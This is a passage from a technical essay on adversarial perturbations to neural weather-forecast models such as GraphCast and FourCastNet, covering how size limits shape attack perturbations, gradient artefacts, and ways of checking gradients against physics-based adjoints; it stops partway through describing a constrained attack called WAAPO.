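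A noisy perturbation found under a root-mean-square or largest-value limit is therefore weak evidence that the network responds only to noise. Under a covariance limit, multiplying almost any gradient by $C$ would make it smoother and better balanced, so a smooth, balanced perturbation is equally weak evidence that the network has learned physics.

### How strongly the limit acts on scale

Suppose $g$ is equally strong in a large-scale pattern and a small-scale one, and the analysis errors in these patterns are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A root-mean-square limit gives both patterns the same amplitude and therefore the same energy. The covariance limit multiplies these amplitudes by the error variances, 1 and 0.01. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the large-scale pattern then has 10,000 times the energy of the small-scale one.

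Real errors in this example have an energy ratio of only 100 to 1, so the optimal perturbation is much smoother than a typical error, even though its covariance-weighted distance is ordinary. The ratio of its spectrum to that of the reference errors would fall towards fine scales. A covariance limit keeps a perturbation from being too unlikely overall but doesn't make it a typical sample of the errors.

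The limit also cannot fully remove the effect of a noisy gradient. If $g$ were ten times stronger in the small-scale pattern, the energy ratio would be 100 to 1, the same as for real errors. If $g$ were a hundred times stronger there, the ratio would return to 1 to 1.

The covariance limit weakens the attack moderately. In this example, the covariance-limited perturbation has 71% of the greatest effect possible at the same root-mean-square size. At equal covariance-weighted distance, a perturbation proportional to $g$ has only about 20% of the effect of the covariance-limited one.

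A largest-value limit adds fine structure that the gradient may not contain at all. If $g$ is a sine wave, its sign is a square wave, which has the Fourier series

$$\mathrm{sign}(\sin x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \frac{\sin 3x}{3} + \frac{\sin 5x}{5} + \cdots\right).$$

The original wavelength accounts for $\tfrac{1}{2}(4/\pi)^2 \approx 0.81$ of the square wave's variance of 1. The other 19% or so is in higher harmonics, with about 9% in the third and 3% in the fifth. A smooth sensitivity with a wavelength of 5,000 km would therefore produce a perturbation with some variance at 1,667 km, 1,000 km and shorter wavelengths. Variance in the harmonics falls off as the inverse square of the wavenumber, like the spectrum of a sharp-edged mask, because the perturbation jumps wherever the gradient changes sign.

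The sign rule distorts the spectrum far more when the gradient is concentrated in one area. Suppose 1% of the input values have a gradient of magnitude 1 and the other 99% have a gradient of magnitude 0.001 with random signs. The weak 99% receive 0.01% of the perturbation's variance under a root-mean-square limit, but 99% of it under the sign rule, where they contribute about 9% of the effect. A map of the sign-rule perturbation would look like noise over nearly the whole globe, even if the forecast depended mainly on a smooth pattern in one storm track.

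A cap produces this form only if the optimizer pushes the values to the cap. If it did, a histogram of $\delta$ shows the values concentrated at $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$.

### Repeated steps, momentum and scaling

Most attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and scale or clip the perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit. The number of steps can itself change the scales. Take a loss that measures the squared distance between the forecast and a target, and a forecast that responds linearly. For a pattern that the forecast multiplies by $\sigma$, with a distance $c$ still to cover, gradient descent from zero with step size $\alpha$ gives, after $k$ steps,

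$$\delta_k = \frac{c}{\sigma}\left[1-(1-\alpha\sigma^2)^k\right] .$$

If one pattern grows tenfold during the forecast and another shrinks to a tenth, with $c = 1$ for both and $\alpha = 0.01$, their amplitudes after one optimization step are 0.1 and 0.001. After 100 steps, both are about 0.1. If the optimization runs to convergence without a size limit, the shrinking pattern reaches an amplitude of 10, a hundred times that of the growing one. Patterns that the forecast damps need very large starting amplitudes to have much effect, and the optimization reaches those amplitudes if it runs long enough.

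Meteorologists found the same behaviour in physics-based models. *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations* (Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson, 2004) describes earlier work at ECMWF that stopped after three iterations, because further iterations would amplify noise in the directions that the model contracts. In the paper's own example, a temperature change of 1.2 K over Japan corrected a forecast error of up to 12 K two days later. Going from one iteration to three kept the overall pattern but added finer structures, as well as new large ones over south-eastern Europe. Attacks that differ only in their number of steps may therefore have different spectra.

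Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average, $m_k = \beta m_{k-1} + (1-\beta)g_k$. If each gradient contains independent noise, averaging divides the noise variance by $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which is 19 for the common choice of $\beta = 0.9$. This helps against a model such as GenCast, where the gradient varies with the random draw. Averaging does not remove noise that is the same at every step, including fine-scale noise from the network's structure.

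Using the Adam optimizer can also bring back the sign rule unintentionally. Adam divides the averaged gradient at each input value by the recent root-mean-square gradient at that value. On the first step these are equal in magnitude, so every value moves by the same amount, up or down. An attack that uses Adam can therefore begin with a square-edged pattern even if it has a root-mean-square limit.

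Networks usually receive each variable after division by a standard deviation $s$, and attackers often measure $\delta$ in these units. The gradient with respect to the scaled value is $s$ times the physical gradient, and converting the result back to physical units multiplies by $s$ again. A root-mean-square limit on the scaled values therefore gives

$$\delta_i \propto s_i^2\, g_i .$$

This is the covariance formula with a matrix that contains only variances. The matrix sets the relative sizes of wind and temperature changes but includes no correlations between places or variables. Doubling $s$ for one variable quadruples its change relative to the others, so the result depends heavily on whether $s$ describes the range of the weather or the error of the analysis. Under a largest-value limit, the change is proportional to $s$ rather than $s^2$.

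When each variable has its own root-mean-square limit, the linear optimum perturbs every variable up to its limit, even one that hardly affects $J$. A large humidity change in such an attack therefore does not show that the forecast is sensitive to humidity.

Latitude weighting matters because cells on a regular grid shrink towards the poles. If the forecast is equally sensitive to equal areas, the gradient at a grid point is proportional to the cosine of its latitude. An unweighted root-mean-square limit then produces a perturbation that is half as strong at 60° as at the equator, for no physical reason. Weighting the limit by area replaces $g_i$ with $g_i/\cos\phi_i$ and removes this dependence on the grid, but it also magnifies any noise in the gradient near the poles, by a factor of nearly six at 80°. The sign rule gives the same perturbation with or without the weighting, because dividing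 by a positive number does not change a sign.

### Point, regional and whole-field targets

The loss determines the map from which the backward calculation starts. If the loss is the temperature at one grid point, that map is nonzero only at that point. This spike contains every spatial scale down to the grid spacing, so the target itself does not favour smooth patterns.

A regional average suppresses waves much shorter than the region. Averaging over a width $D$ multiplies a wave of length $\lambda$ by $\sin(\pi D/\lambda)/(\pi D/\lambda)$. If $D$ is 1,000 km, a 5,000-km wave keeps 94% of its amplitude, but a 400-km wave keeps only 13%. The perturbation to the starting state may still contain fine-scale structure, because small structures can grow into large ones during the forecast.

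When the loss is a squared error over the whole field, the backward calculation starts from the difference between the forecast and the target, so the perturbation depends on where the two differ. It usually has several separate patches, each upstream of a different error. Isaksen and colleagues used this type of loss for all latitudes north of 30° N. Weighting the loss by area prevents the closely spaced grid points near the poles from dominating it. Whether to weight the size limit is a separate choice.

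Some attackers have no particular target and only want the forecast to move as far as possible from the undisturbed one. The gradient of the squared distance is then zero at the start, because the two forecasts are still identical. The best small perturbation is the leading singular vector. If $M$ is the matrix that carries small changes through the forecast and $D$ now denotes the matrix that defines the final norm, it satisfies

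$$\sigma^2\,\delta = C\,M^{\top} D M\,\delta ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the growth factor. The matrix $D$ can restrict the measurement to one region or variable, as Leutbecher and Palmer note. $C$ multiplies a gradient here too, so the limit on size affects singular vectors in the same way as attacks with a fixed target.

The two methods also give similar results in practice. According to *Developments in 4D-Var and Kalman Filtering*, gradient-based corrections and singular vectors with a common norm both peak at around 750 hPa and tilt backwards with height. In one study it cites, the leading 30 singular vectors together described much of the variance of the corrections. Research on the norms of singular vectors is therefore also relevant to adversarial perturbations.

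### The starting norm in physics-based models

Denhard (2020) reproduces a slide from Martin Leutbecher's ECMWF training course that shows two extreme cases. Limiting the enstrophy (the mean square vorticity) of the starting perturbation gives planetary-scale singular vectors. Limiting the variance of the streamfunction, whose contours follow the rotational wind, favours structures smaller than ordinary weather systems.

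The covariance formula explains the difference. For the same kinetic energy, enstrophy is proportional to $l(l+1)$, so a pattern at $l = 100$ has 92 times the enstrophy of one at $l = 10$. If the gradient with respect to equal-energy patterns is the same at both scales, the enstrophy limit makes the perturbation's amplitude 92 times larger at $l = 10$ than at $l = 100$, and its energy about 8,400 times larger. Under the streamfunction limit, the $l = 100$ pattern is larger by the same factors.

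Critics of singular vectors saw this dependence on the norm as a defect, since a rival method, breeding, doesn't require choosing one. Palmer sees it as a strength, because the errors of the analysis determine which norm is appropriate. *Singular vectors, metrics, and adaptive observations* (Palmer and colleagues, 1998) had already argued that, in principle, the purpose of the calculation determines the norm. Improving a forecast requires a norm based on the statistics of analysis error, while studying how weather systems develop requires a different one. By the same reasoning, an attacker who is only looking for weaknesses in a network may use any convenient size limit, but claiming that the resulting perturbation could be an analysis error requires a limit based on the analysis-error covariance.

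In practice, ECMWF has used the total energy norm, which sums the squared wind changes, the squared temperature changes multiplied by $c_p/T_r$, and a surface pressure term, where $c_p$ is the specific heat of air and $T_r$ is a reference temperature. With $T_r$ = 300 K, a 1 K change counts as much as a wind change of 1.8 metres per second. This norm weights each variable and layer sensibly but includes no correlations.

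Isaksen and colleagues used corrections to ECMWF forecasts from December 2001 and January 2002 to compare the energy norm with two others, one based on the background-error covariance and the other on an approximate Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the function that the assimilation minimizes, and its inverse estimates the analysis-error covariance. The energy-norm corrections had the finest scales, tilted most strongly with height and often formed wave trains. The other corrections looked more like ordinary analysis increments. Their temperature spectra peaked at $l$ = 5–10 and their vorticity spectra at $l$ = 15–25, close to the peaks for the weather, and they changed the wind more and the temperature less. Over eastern Japan, the energy-norm correction sometimes had the opposite sign, as in the two-point example.

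All three sets of corrections improved forecasts for days 2 to 7 by similar amounts. Success in changing a forecast is therefore very weak evidence that a perturbation has the right structure.

Hamill, Snyder and Whitaker (2003), in *Ensemble forecasts and the properties of flow-dependent analysis-error covariance singular vectors*, found a similar contrast using a covariance that changed with the weather. They assimilated simulated weather-balloon observations into a 400-member ensemble and found the combination of members whose 48-hour forecasts varied most. Applying the same combination to the members' analyses gave the starting structure. These covariance-based singular vectors were deep, had the scale of ordinary weather systems, peaked near the tropopause and tilted little. The energy-based ones were smaller, tilted against the wind shear and were strongest in the lower and middle troposphere.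 Hamill and colleagues warn that such a difference may mean the energy-based structures are statistically unlikely to occur as errors.

However, *The characteristics of Hessian singular vectors using an advanced data assimilation scheme* (2009) reports that energy-based and Hessian-based singular vectors at ECMWF had similar spectra and vertical profiles of energy. The study's Hessian included all the observation types that ECMWF assimilated, and its background-error statistics came from an ensemble of assimilations, which gave tighter correlations than earlier estimates. The similarity disappeared when observations were left out of the Hessian. Denser observations tended to make the singular vectors smaller.

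These results are less contradictory than they look. Observations mainly reduce large-scale errors, so a denser network brings the covariance limit closer to the energy limit. Hamill and colleagues simulated a sparse network with a model that resolved no wavelength shorter than about 1,300 km. Isaksen and colleagues used a Hessian that included only 100 leading patterns of observational influence, which they suggest may be too few to represent the smaller scales. They also mention a case study of a 1999 storm in which the exact Hessian gave tilted temperature patterns similar to those from the energy norm.

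Small scale and a tilt with height do not by themselves make a perturbation to a modern analysis implausible. Constraining the perturbation with the background-error covariance, the matrix most readily available to forecasting centres, would make it too smooth.

Even under a better norm, an effective perturbation also need not match a real error. Isaksen and colleagues checked their corrections against hourly observations from aircraft, satellites, balloons and ground stations. Many of the hourly samples contained around 100,000 observations. With both the energy norm and the Hessian, the corrected forecasts fitted the observations worse than the originals for about the first 12 hours, and better after that. They report similar results for the background-error norm. The result was clearest against American wind profilers, which mostly measure the levels where the corrections were largest.

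This test assumes that a more accurate analysis should be closer to the observations. Isaksen and colleagues defend that assumption because, they argue, the assimilation probably gave observations too little weight in the sensitive regions. They suggest reasons for the failure, including poor covariance estimates, model error and the assumption that errors grow linearly.

### Where the linear argument stops holding

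Leutbecher and Palmer estimate that perturbations hundreds of kilometres across stay in the linear regime for about one to two days if they start as large as a typical analysis error. Smaller perturbations stay in it longer. At the growth rate in the Japanese example, tenfold in 48 hours, a perturbation that starts a tenth as large would gain about two more days. An attack's perturbation may still leave the linear regime well before the target time if the attack targets day five or allows changes of several standard deviations.

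The gradient at the undisturbed state is then a poor guide to which perturbation changes the forecast most. In *Krylov Methods for Adjoint-Free Singular Vector Based Perturbations in Dynamical Systems*, Winkler, Denhard and Schmitt (2019) describe the alternative, a conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation, which is the perturbation of a fixed amplitude that moves the full nonlinear forecast furthest. Its shape can change with the amplitude. Finding it takes a lot of computation in a physics-based model, so they approximate fast-growing perturbations from a limited number of full forecasts, without an adjoint. Researchers have since extended this approach to Pangu-Weather.

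The derivatives are easier to obtain with a neural network. Scher and Messori (2020), in *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, computed the full matrix of derivatives for a small network that forecast only 500-hPa geopotential over the Northern Hemisphere. They found its singular vectors using the Euclidean norm, which is equivalent to an unweighted root-mean-square limit. On their regular 2.5-degree grid, this norm gave high latitudes too much weight, and it did not account for correlations between errors.

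The three formulas still hold for a nonlinear model at any smooth local optimum where the perturbation has reached its limit and the gradient is not zero, provided that $g$ is the gradient at the attacked state. Under a root-mean-square limit, for example, $\delta$ must be parallel to that gradient, and if it isn't, the optimizer stopped too early. The covariance still smooths the gradient in the same way, but the gradient at the attacked state may look quite different from the one at the start.

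The formulas fail when the forecast reaches its target before the perturbation reaches its size limit. The gradient of the loss is zero there, and many perturbations may do equally well. If the forecast is linear and has five million adjustable values, a single point target determines the perturbation along only one direction. Plain gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest root-mean-square size, but another optimizer or starting point may find one with a very different spectrum.

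Running the forecast with $\delta$, $-\delta$ and $\delta/2$ takes little compute and shows which regime applies. In the linear regime, $-\delta$ produces the same response as $\delta$ with the opposite sign, and $\delta/2$ produces a response half as large.

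## Telling learned dynamics from model artefacts in the gradient

An attack follows the network's gradient, so wherever that gradient differs from the real atmosphere's sensitivity, the attack exploits a model artefact.

Any noise in GraphCast's gradient comes from the network itself, not from mistakes in computing the gradient. In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) applied GraphCast's derivatives forwards and backwards, and the two results agreed to 15 digits. The derivatives also matched the forecast's actual response to small changes.

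### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate gradients

Training usually rewards accurate forecasts, which do not guarantee accurate derivatives. Suppose the correct forecast is $F(x)$ and the network computes

$$\hat F(x) = F(x) + \epsilon\,\sin(kx).$$

The forecast is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, but its derivative can be wrong by as much as $\epsilon k$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, the derivative error can reach 1.

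Inputs that always vary together cause a different problem. Let $x$ and $y$ be two inputs that are equal in every training example, as a layer's thickness and its suitably scaled temperature nearly are, and let the correct forecast be $x$. Then

$$\hat F(x,y) = (1+c)\,x - c\,y$$

is perfect on the training data for any value of $c$. Its gradient is $(1+c,\,-c)$, or $(51, -50)$ if $c = 50$. Raising both inputs by 1 always raises the forecast by 1, as it should, but changing only one of them can have almost any effect. Training methods that favour small weights make extreme values of $c$ less likely, but the data do not exclude them. Real weather states determine the gradient only in the directions in which real states differ, and an attack without a covariance limit can use all the others.

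Experiments with known equations confirm that forecast skill is a poor guide to the accuracy of a model's gradients. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* trained a small network on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data, yet its sensitivities could differ most from the true ones where its forecasts were best.

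*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* used a harder problem, convection in a two-dimensional fluid heated from below. It trained four types of network on the same simulations and computed the gradient of a small region's mean temperature with respect to the state up to 20 steps earlier. The simulation's adjoint gave the correct gradients for comparison. All four networks forecast well, with average relative errors below about 0.12 after 100 steps, but their gradients differed widely.

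| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of gradient | Cosine with true gradient | Length relative to true gradient | Exaggeration of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 | about 7 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | about 3 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 | about 7 |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the study's averages. If the network's gradient is $r$ times as long as the true one and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, the relative error $e$ satisfies $e^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$. A small perturbation along the network's gradient has $r/c$ times as large an effect in the network as in the real system. An attack on the Swin Transformer would therefore appear about seven times as effective as it really was.

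A cosine of 0.3 between a model's gradient and the true gradient is far better than chance. With five million inputs, a random pattern would typically have a cosine of about 0.0004. A gradient can therefore look mostly like noise and still contain a lot of real information about the true gradient. The Swin Transformer's temperature sensitivity had patches of mixed sign where the true sensitivity had a continuous band. Pangu-Weather uses a variant of this architecture and FourCastNet uses AFNO, but small networks trained on convection may not represent global weather models.

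### Sensitivities that follow the weather

The best evidence that a weather network has learned real sensitivities comes from a study of Xynthia, a cyclone that struck western Europe in February 2010. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025) summarizes the study, which Jorge Baño-Medina led at the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E). The study used a spherical Fourier network to calculate how kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. It compared the results with sensitivities from earlier work that used a physics-based adjoint.

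The two sets of patterns were consistent in space and time. When the researchers scaled perturbations based on these sensitivities to the estimated uncertainty of the starting state, the network's response also closely resembled that of the physics-based model. This second comparison is more informative than the first because it tests the size of the sensitivity as well as its pattern.

The maps use a separate colour scale for each panel, so a sensitivity ten times too strong could look correct. The variables also differ slightly between the maps. At 700 hPa, the physics-based map uses potential temperature and the network's map uses ordinary temperature, but this hardly matters because the two differ by a constant factor of about 1.11 at that level. The comparison of water vapour with column-integrated water vapour is less exact. The target was also favourable to the network, because averaging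 over a region suppresses fine structure.

Results from a single storm may not generalize either. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, recall their first experiment, on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Starting states optimized for GraphCast improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecasts by a comparable amount, which suggested that model error played little part. When they repeated the experiment on 732 dates, the average benefit to Pangu-Weather was much smaller.

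ECMWF's GraphDOP forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis, so its gradients show which measurements affect a forecast. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) examined forecasts of surface pressure in Ireland on 8 November 2022, when the former Hurricane Martin arrived. In the 24-hour forecast, the most influential satellite measurements of water vapour were slightly to the west, where the storm was at the time. In the 48- and 72-hour forecasts, they were farther west, around the low-pressure systems upstream.

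In another test, a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, depended mainly on measurements to its west, where the prevailing wind comes from. The pattern was weak after 1,500 training iterations and clear after 50,000, so training must have produced much of it.

But GraphDOP's architecture limits how far information can travel in each layer, which partly explains the absence of sensitivity at great distances. The Kerguelen map highlights only sensitivities significantly different from zero, which would hide weak noise. Laloyaux and colleagues also used a reduced version of the model, made no comparison with an adjoint and described part of their interpretation as speculation.

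*Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* tested its network's gradients against large, realistic changes. When it replaced the predicted state of the tropics with ERA5 during the forecast, medium-range forecasts for the mid-latitudes hardly improved. The average gradient of the mid-latitude forecast error was also negligible in the tropics. This agreement supports using the gradient to find influential regions, although both results come from the same network on a coarse three-degree grid. The paper also cites an earlier network whose 850 hPa temperature forecasts depended on an implausibly wide area.

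### Noise in GraphCast and NeuralGCM

Tian and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about GraphCast. Starting from ERA5 on 1 January 2022, they changed the eastward wind at one point in the core of a 250 hPa jet stream and compared GraphCast's linear response after six hours with that of MPAS-A, a physics-based model.

Both models had a response downstream, as expected from a Rossby wave (a large-scale wave in the jet stream), but the responses differed in distance and strength and had opposite signs at jet level. GraphCast also had a strong response at the perturbed point, extending to the levels above and below, while MPAS-A had none there. A jet of 60 metres per second carries air about 1,300 km in six hours, so a change in its core should not stay in place.

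They also worked backwards, from the temperature at that point to the state six hours earlier.

| Input | GraphCast | MPAS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Sensitivity only at the target point | Wave pattern upstream |
| Eastward wind | Similar pattern upstream, but noisy from level to level and with a spike at the target | Smooth and coherent |
| Specific humidity | About ten times stronger, with large values above 250 hPa and a spike at the target | Weaker, with no matching signal at those heights |

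NeuralGCM did better, with recognizable patterns upstream, but it had noise at several vertical levels, mostly in temperature. Tian and colleagues suspect that the noise comes from the neural part of this hybrid model, which represents clouds, radiation and other unresolved processes. They do not identify a specific cause in GraphCast or give a spectrum for either model.

GraphCast's design suggests a cause for the spike. The network computes the change over six hours and adds it to the latest state. Leaving out the earlier of its two input states, one can write a step and its matrix of derivatives as

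$$x(t+\Delta t) = x(t) + N\big(x(t)\big), \qquad A = I + \frac{\partial N}{\partial x}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ copies any change to the same place six hours later. To move a feature downstream, $N$ has to cancel it at the old position and create it at the new one. Training teaches the network to move real weather systems this way, but ERA5 contains no isolated one-point spikes. A simple test would be to spread the initial change over several hundred kilometres and see whether the stationary response disappears.

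This explanation can be compatible with the evidence that GraphCast damps noise. A spike that halved at every step would still be prominent after six hours, but only 0.4% of it would be left after two days. If the spike does decay like this, it matters mainly for attacks on short forecasts.

The comparison with MPAS-A is also somewhat biased against GraphCast. The adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out unresolved processes such as convection, so it misses most of the ways humidity can affect the weather, which could account for some of the tenfold difference. This explanation is weaker above 250 hPa, where the air contains very little vapour, but the units exaggerate the sensitivity there. GraphCast receives humidity divided by its usual variation, which is perhaps a hundred times smaller at those heights than near the ground, so the same response to a typical change looks a hundred times stronger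 per gram of vapour. Multiplying the sensitivity at each level by the typical analysis error would give a better comparison.

GraphCast's missing temperature sensitivity may come from inputs that vary together. The network also receives geopotential, so it could derive upstream temperatures from layer thickness. In a physics-based model, changing the temperature also affects the pressure field. Comparing the two models' responses to balanced changes would be fairer. The spike and the vertical noise in the wind sensitivity are harder to explain this way.

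### What later assimilation work changed

Tian and colleagues warned that using GraphCast's derivatives to assimilate even one observation would produce noisy corrections with unphysical structures far from that observation. *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model* (Hakim, Whitaker and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this concern for NeuralGCM. It uses the model's gradients to find starting states whose forecasts fit surface-pressure observations over the next two to seven days. The method omits the background-error covariance, which normally smooths and balances such corrections.

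They repeated this every six hours for three months, and the analyses remained stable. With a four-day window, the error in 500-hPa height relative to ERA5 fell to 10.65 metres at best, compared with 23.92 metres for the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which assimilated the same observations. Even at the end of the window, where no later observations could help, the error was 14.7 metres. The winds were also more accurate, although the method used only pressure observations. Gradients dominated by noise could hardly have produced analyses this accurate.

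However, some noise remained, and Hakim and colleagues needed a penalty on rapid changes in the first time step to keep short-lived errors from building up in the starting state. Even with the penalty, the error dropped sharply at the beginning of each window, which they attribute to remaining features that decay quickly. They also set the gradients of all moisture variables to zero.

The number of observations probably helped too. A four-day window includes 33 observation times with 6,000 to 12,000 observations each, so at least about 200,000 observations constrain every correction. An attack that targets the weather at one place has no comparable constraint, so noise in the gradient can affect the perturbation more. The success with NeuralGCM may not carry over to GraphCast, which has no physics-based solver. GraphDOP's published sensitivities do not settle whether it does, because they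 concern satellite measurements rather than gridded wind and temperature.

### What an average of 732 cases hides

The corrections to GraphCast's starting states found by Vonich and Hakim look much cleaner than the derivatives described by Tian and colleagues. Vonich and Hakim optimized forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC on every day of 2020, gradually extending the period from 2 to 14 days. The ten-day error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. On average, the corrections formed large, coherent patterns that make meteorological sense, with cooler air over the subtropical oceans where low cloud is common and warmer, moister air in the tropical rain belt.

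But averaging hides whatever is specific to one date, and the sizes in Vonich and Hakim show how much that is.

| Variable | Typical size of the average pattern | Standard deviation between cases |
|---|---|---|
| Eastward wind, 200 hPa | 0.04 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
| Height, 500 hPa | 0.63 m | 5.0 m |
| Specific humidity, 700 hPa | 0.02 g/kg | 0.08 g/kg |
| Temperature, 850 hPa | 0.04 K | 0.33 K |

For wind, height and temperature, the average pattern accounts for only a few percent of the mean square size of the corrections. The average also contains some noise. In the temperature map, this noise would be about $0.33/\sqrt{732} \approx 0.012$ K if the 732 cases were independent, and it is larger because neighbouring dates are correlated. The smooth maps are therefore consistent with the noisy derivatives.

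In the part of the corrections that varies between cases, the correlation between dates fades with time about as quickly as it does for weather anomalies in ERA5, which suggests that much of this part follows the weather. This does not prove that the corrections are physical, because artefacts that depend on the flow would fade at a similar rate. Other artefacts are fixed in place, such as the imprint of GraphCast's internal mesh. Vonich and Hakim suspect that this imprint comes from the layers that transfer data between the mesh and the latitude–longitude grid.

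They also give several reasons to doubt that their method amounts to an adversarial attack. One is that attacks maximize the loss, whereas their method minimizes it. This is a weak argument, because a targeted attack also minimizes a loss, namely the distance to the attacker's chosen forecast. A test for the first two weeks of January 2020 provides better evidence. They started the optimization from a random state in the climatological record, and it still ended close to the optimized state for the correct date. Fitting 56 consecutive weather states evidently leaves little freedom in the solution, far less than an attack with a single target does. But a well-determined solution can still compensate for the model's biases.

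### Correcting the analysis or correcting the model

Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the optimized states to try to separate model error from starting-state error. On day 4, GraphCast's error fell by 62% on average and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, which they say crudely suggests two parts model error to one part starting-state error. The best Pangu-Weather forecasts improved by 60% on day 10, while some became worse.

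The test put Pangu-Weather at a disadvantage. It could use only one of the two optimized input states, does not take vertical velocity as an input and needed the fields on a finer grid. These differences could make a real correction look specific to GraphCast. Errors that both models learned from ERA5 could make an artefact look like a real correction. Vonich and Hakim add that adversarial examples sometimes transfer between networks, so success in a second model is not conclusive.

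Their November 2026 study shows why forecast error alone cannot settle the matter. To first order, a change $\delta x$ to the starting state and a change $\delta\theta$ to the network's weights alter the forecast by

$$\Delta F \approx A\,\delta x + W\,\delta\theta,$$

where $A$ and $W$ are the corresponding matrices of derivatives. If either term can produce the required change, a better forecast does not reveal which of the two was wrong.

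Vonich and Hakim demonstrated this by adjusting GraphCast's weights separately for each date while keeping the starting state fixed. They used low-rank adaptation, which builds the correction to a large weight matrix from two much smaller matrices. Adjusting 90,112 numbers this way cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, about as much as adjusting the 10.8 million values of the starting state.

They then adjusted both together, varying how strongly the optimization favoured one over the other. The combined correction always cut GraphCast's error in 500-hPa height by 74 to 80%. When the balance shifted from even to strongly favouring the starting state, the benefit of the state change alone rose from 29% to 75% in GraphCast, but only from 8% to 13% in Pangu-Weather. Most of the additional change to the starting state therefore helped only GraphCast.

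Accepting only state changes that also helped Pangu-Weather narrowed the gap between the models, from 64 to 10 percentage points. Few proposed changes passed this test, 17% during the five-day stage of the optimization and 10% during the ten-day stage. (Pangu-Weather's 21% gain in this experiment is a cut in root-mean-square error over ten days. The earlier 21% was a cut in mean squared error on day 4, equivalent to only about 11% in root-mean-square terms.)

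The weight corrections are not a reliable measure of GraphCast's own error, because they worked well only with the state changes found alongside them. Used with the original ERA5 states, they improved the forecast by 7% on day 1 but made it 9% worse on day 5. Vonich and Hakim also say the risk of overfitting makes them less certain of their earlier conclusion that 30-day skill pointed to a longer limit of predictability.

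The number of optimization steps also matters. When Vonich and Hakim stopped the unrestricted optimization at the best point for Pangu-Weather, it outperformed the restricted version on half of the dates. Further steps could eventually worsen Pangu-Weather's forecasts while GraphCast's kept improving. The early steps seem to reflect more of what the two models share, so an attack that runs for hundreds of steps may contain more that is specific to its target model.

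### Checking a gradient without an adjoint

Most people who examine an attack will not have a matching adjoint. For them, the convection study suggests checking whether the gradient is similar across events, agrees with the network's response to actual perturbations, and fits known physical mechanisms. The second check is necessary but weak, because it compares a network only with itself. All four convection networks passed it, including those whose gradients hardly resembled the true one.

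Comparing different architectures is more informative. One can compute gradients of the same forecast quantity in two models, put them on a common grid, multiply them by the typical analysis error and calculate their cosine in separate bands of scale. If the gradients have cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$ with the true one and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between them is

$$c_{12} \approx c_1 c_2 .$$

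Two good gradients, each with a cosine of 0.8 to the true gradient, would then have a cosine of 0.64 with each other, while two poor ones at 0.3 would have a cosine of only 0.09. Low agreement shows that at least one gradient is wrong, but high agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models trained on ERA5 can share errors. If a model does not provide gradients, one can run the perturbation through it instead, as Vonich and Hakim did with Pangu-Weather.

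The gradient should also be stable when the starting state changes slightly. Members of an assimilation ensemble are equally plausible analyses for the same time, so their gradients should be nearly the same if the forecasts are still in the linear regime. A pattern that appears for only one member is either noise or too fragile for an attacker to rely on.

One test is to keep the target time fixed, start the forecast 12 or 24 hours earlier, and see whether the sensitivity moves. In middle latitudes, most of it should shift upstream, as it did in GraphDOP's forecasts for Ireland. A spike that stays at the target location for every lead time suggests a model artefact, although some stationary sensitivity, such as that to sea-surface temperature, is real.

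Imprints of the mesh or of patches are easier to find in an average over many dates, which blurs structure that follows the weather but keeps structure fixed to the network's layout. The average should use the squared gradient, because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. For GraphCast, one can compare this average at points near the corners of the mesh with its value at points farther away. FourCastNet divides its quarter-degree grid into patches of 8 by 8 points, so an imprint would repeat every 2° and produce peaks at zonal wavenumbers 180, 360 and 540.

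It also helps to map the differences between neighbouring points in $\delta$, which can reveal a faint grid pattern that a smooth colour map would hide. *FastNet* reports a related effect in forecasts, where unphysical patterns depend on the network's architecture and are especially prevalent in the horizontal gradients of the fields.

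## Constraining the search to realistic perturbations

An attack that exploits every artefact in a network's gradient tests the network on starting states it may never receive in practice. Forecasters would learn more from the largest forecast error that a realistic error in the analysis could cause. Estimating it means searching only among perturbations that resemble real analysis errors, so a well-constrained attack can serve as a test of robustness. If the forecast still fails under a strict constraint, the model has a weakness that could matter even without an attacker. If the failure disappears, the model may be robust to such errors, or the optimizer may have missed the worst of them.

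The published attacks described here mostly constrain where a perturbation is, how rough it is and how extreme its values are. None imposes geostrophic or hydrostatic balance.

### Selected variables, regional masks and value ranges

Arif and colleagues call their attack on FourCastNet WAAPO, short for Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization. After each of 1,000 optimization steps, the algorithm sets the perturbation to zero in all but the selected variables and everywhere outside a chosen region. These two restrictions hold exactly. The algorithm also adds penalties for extreme values and roughness to the loss:

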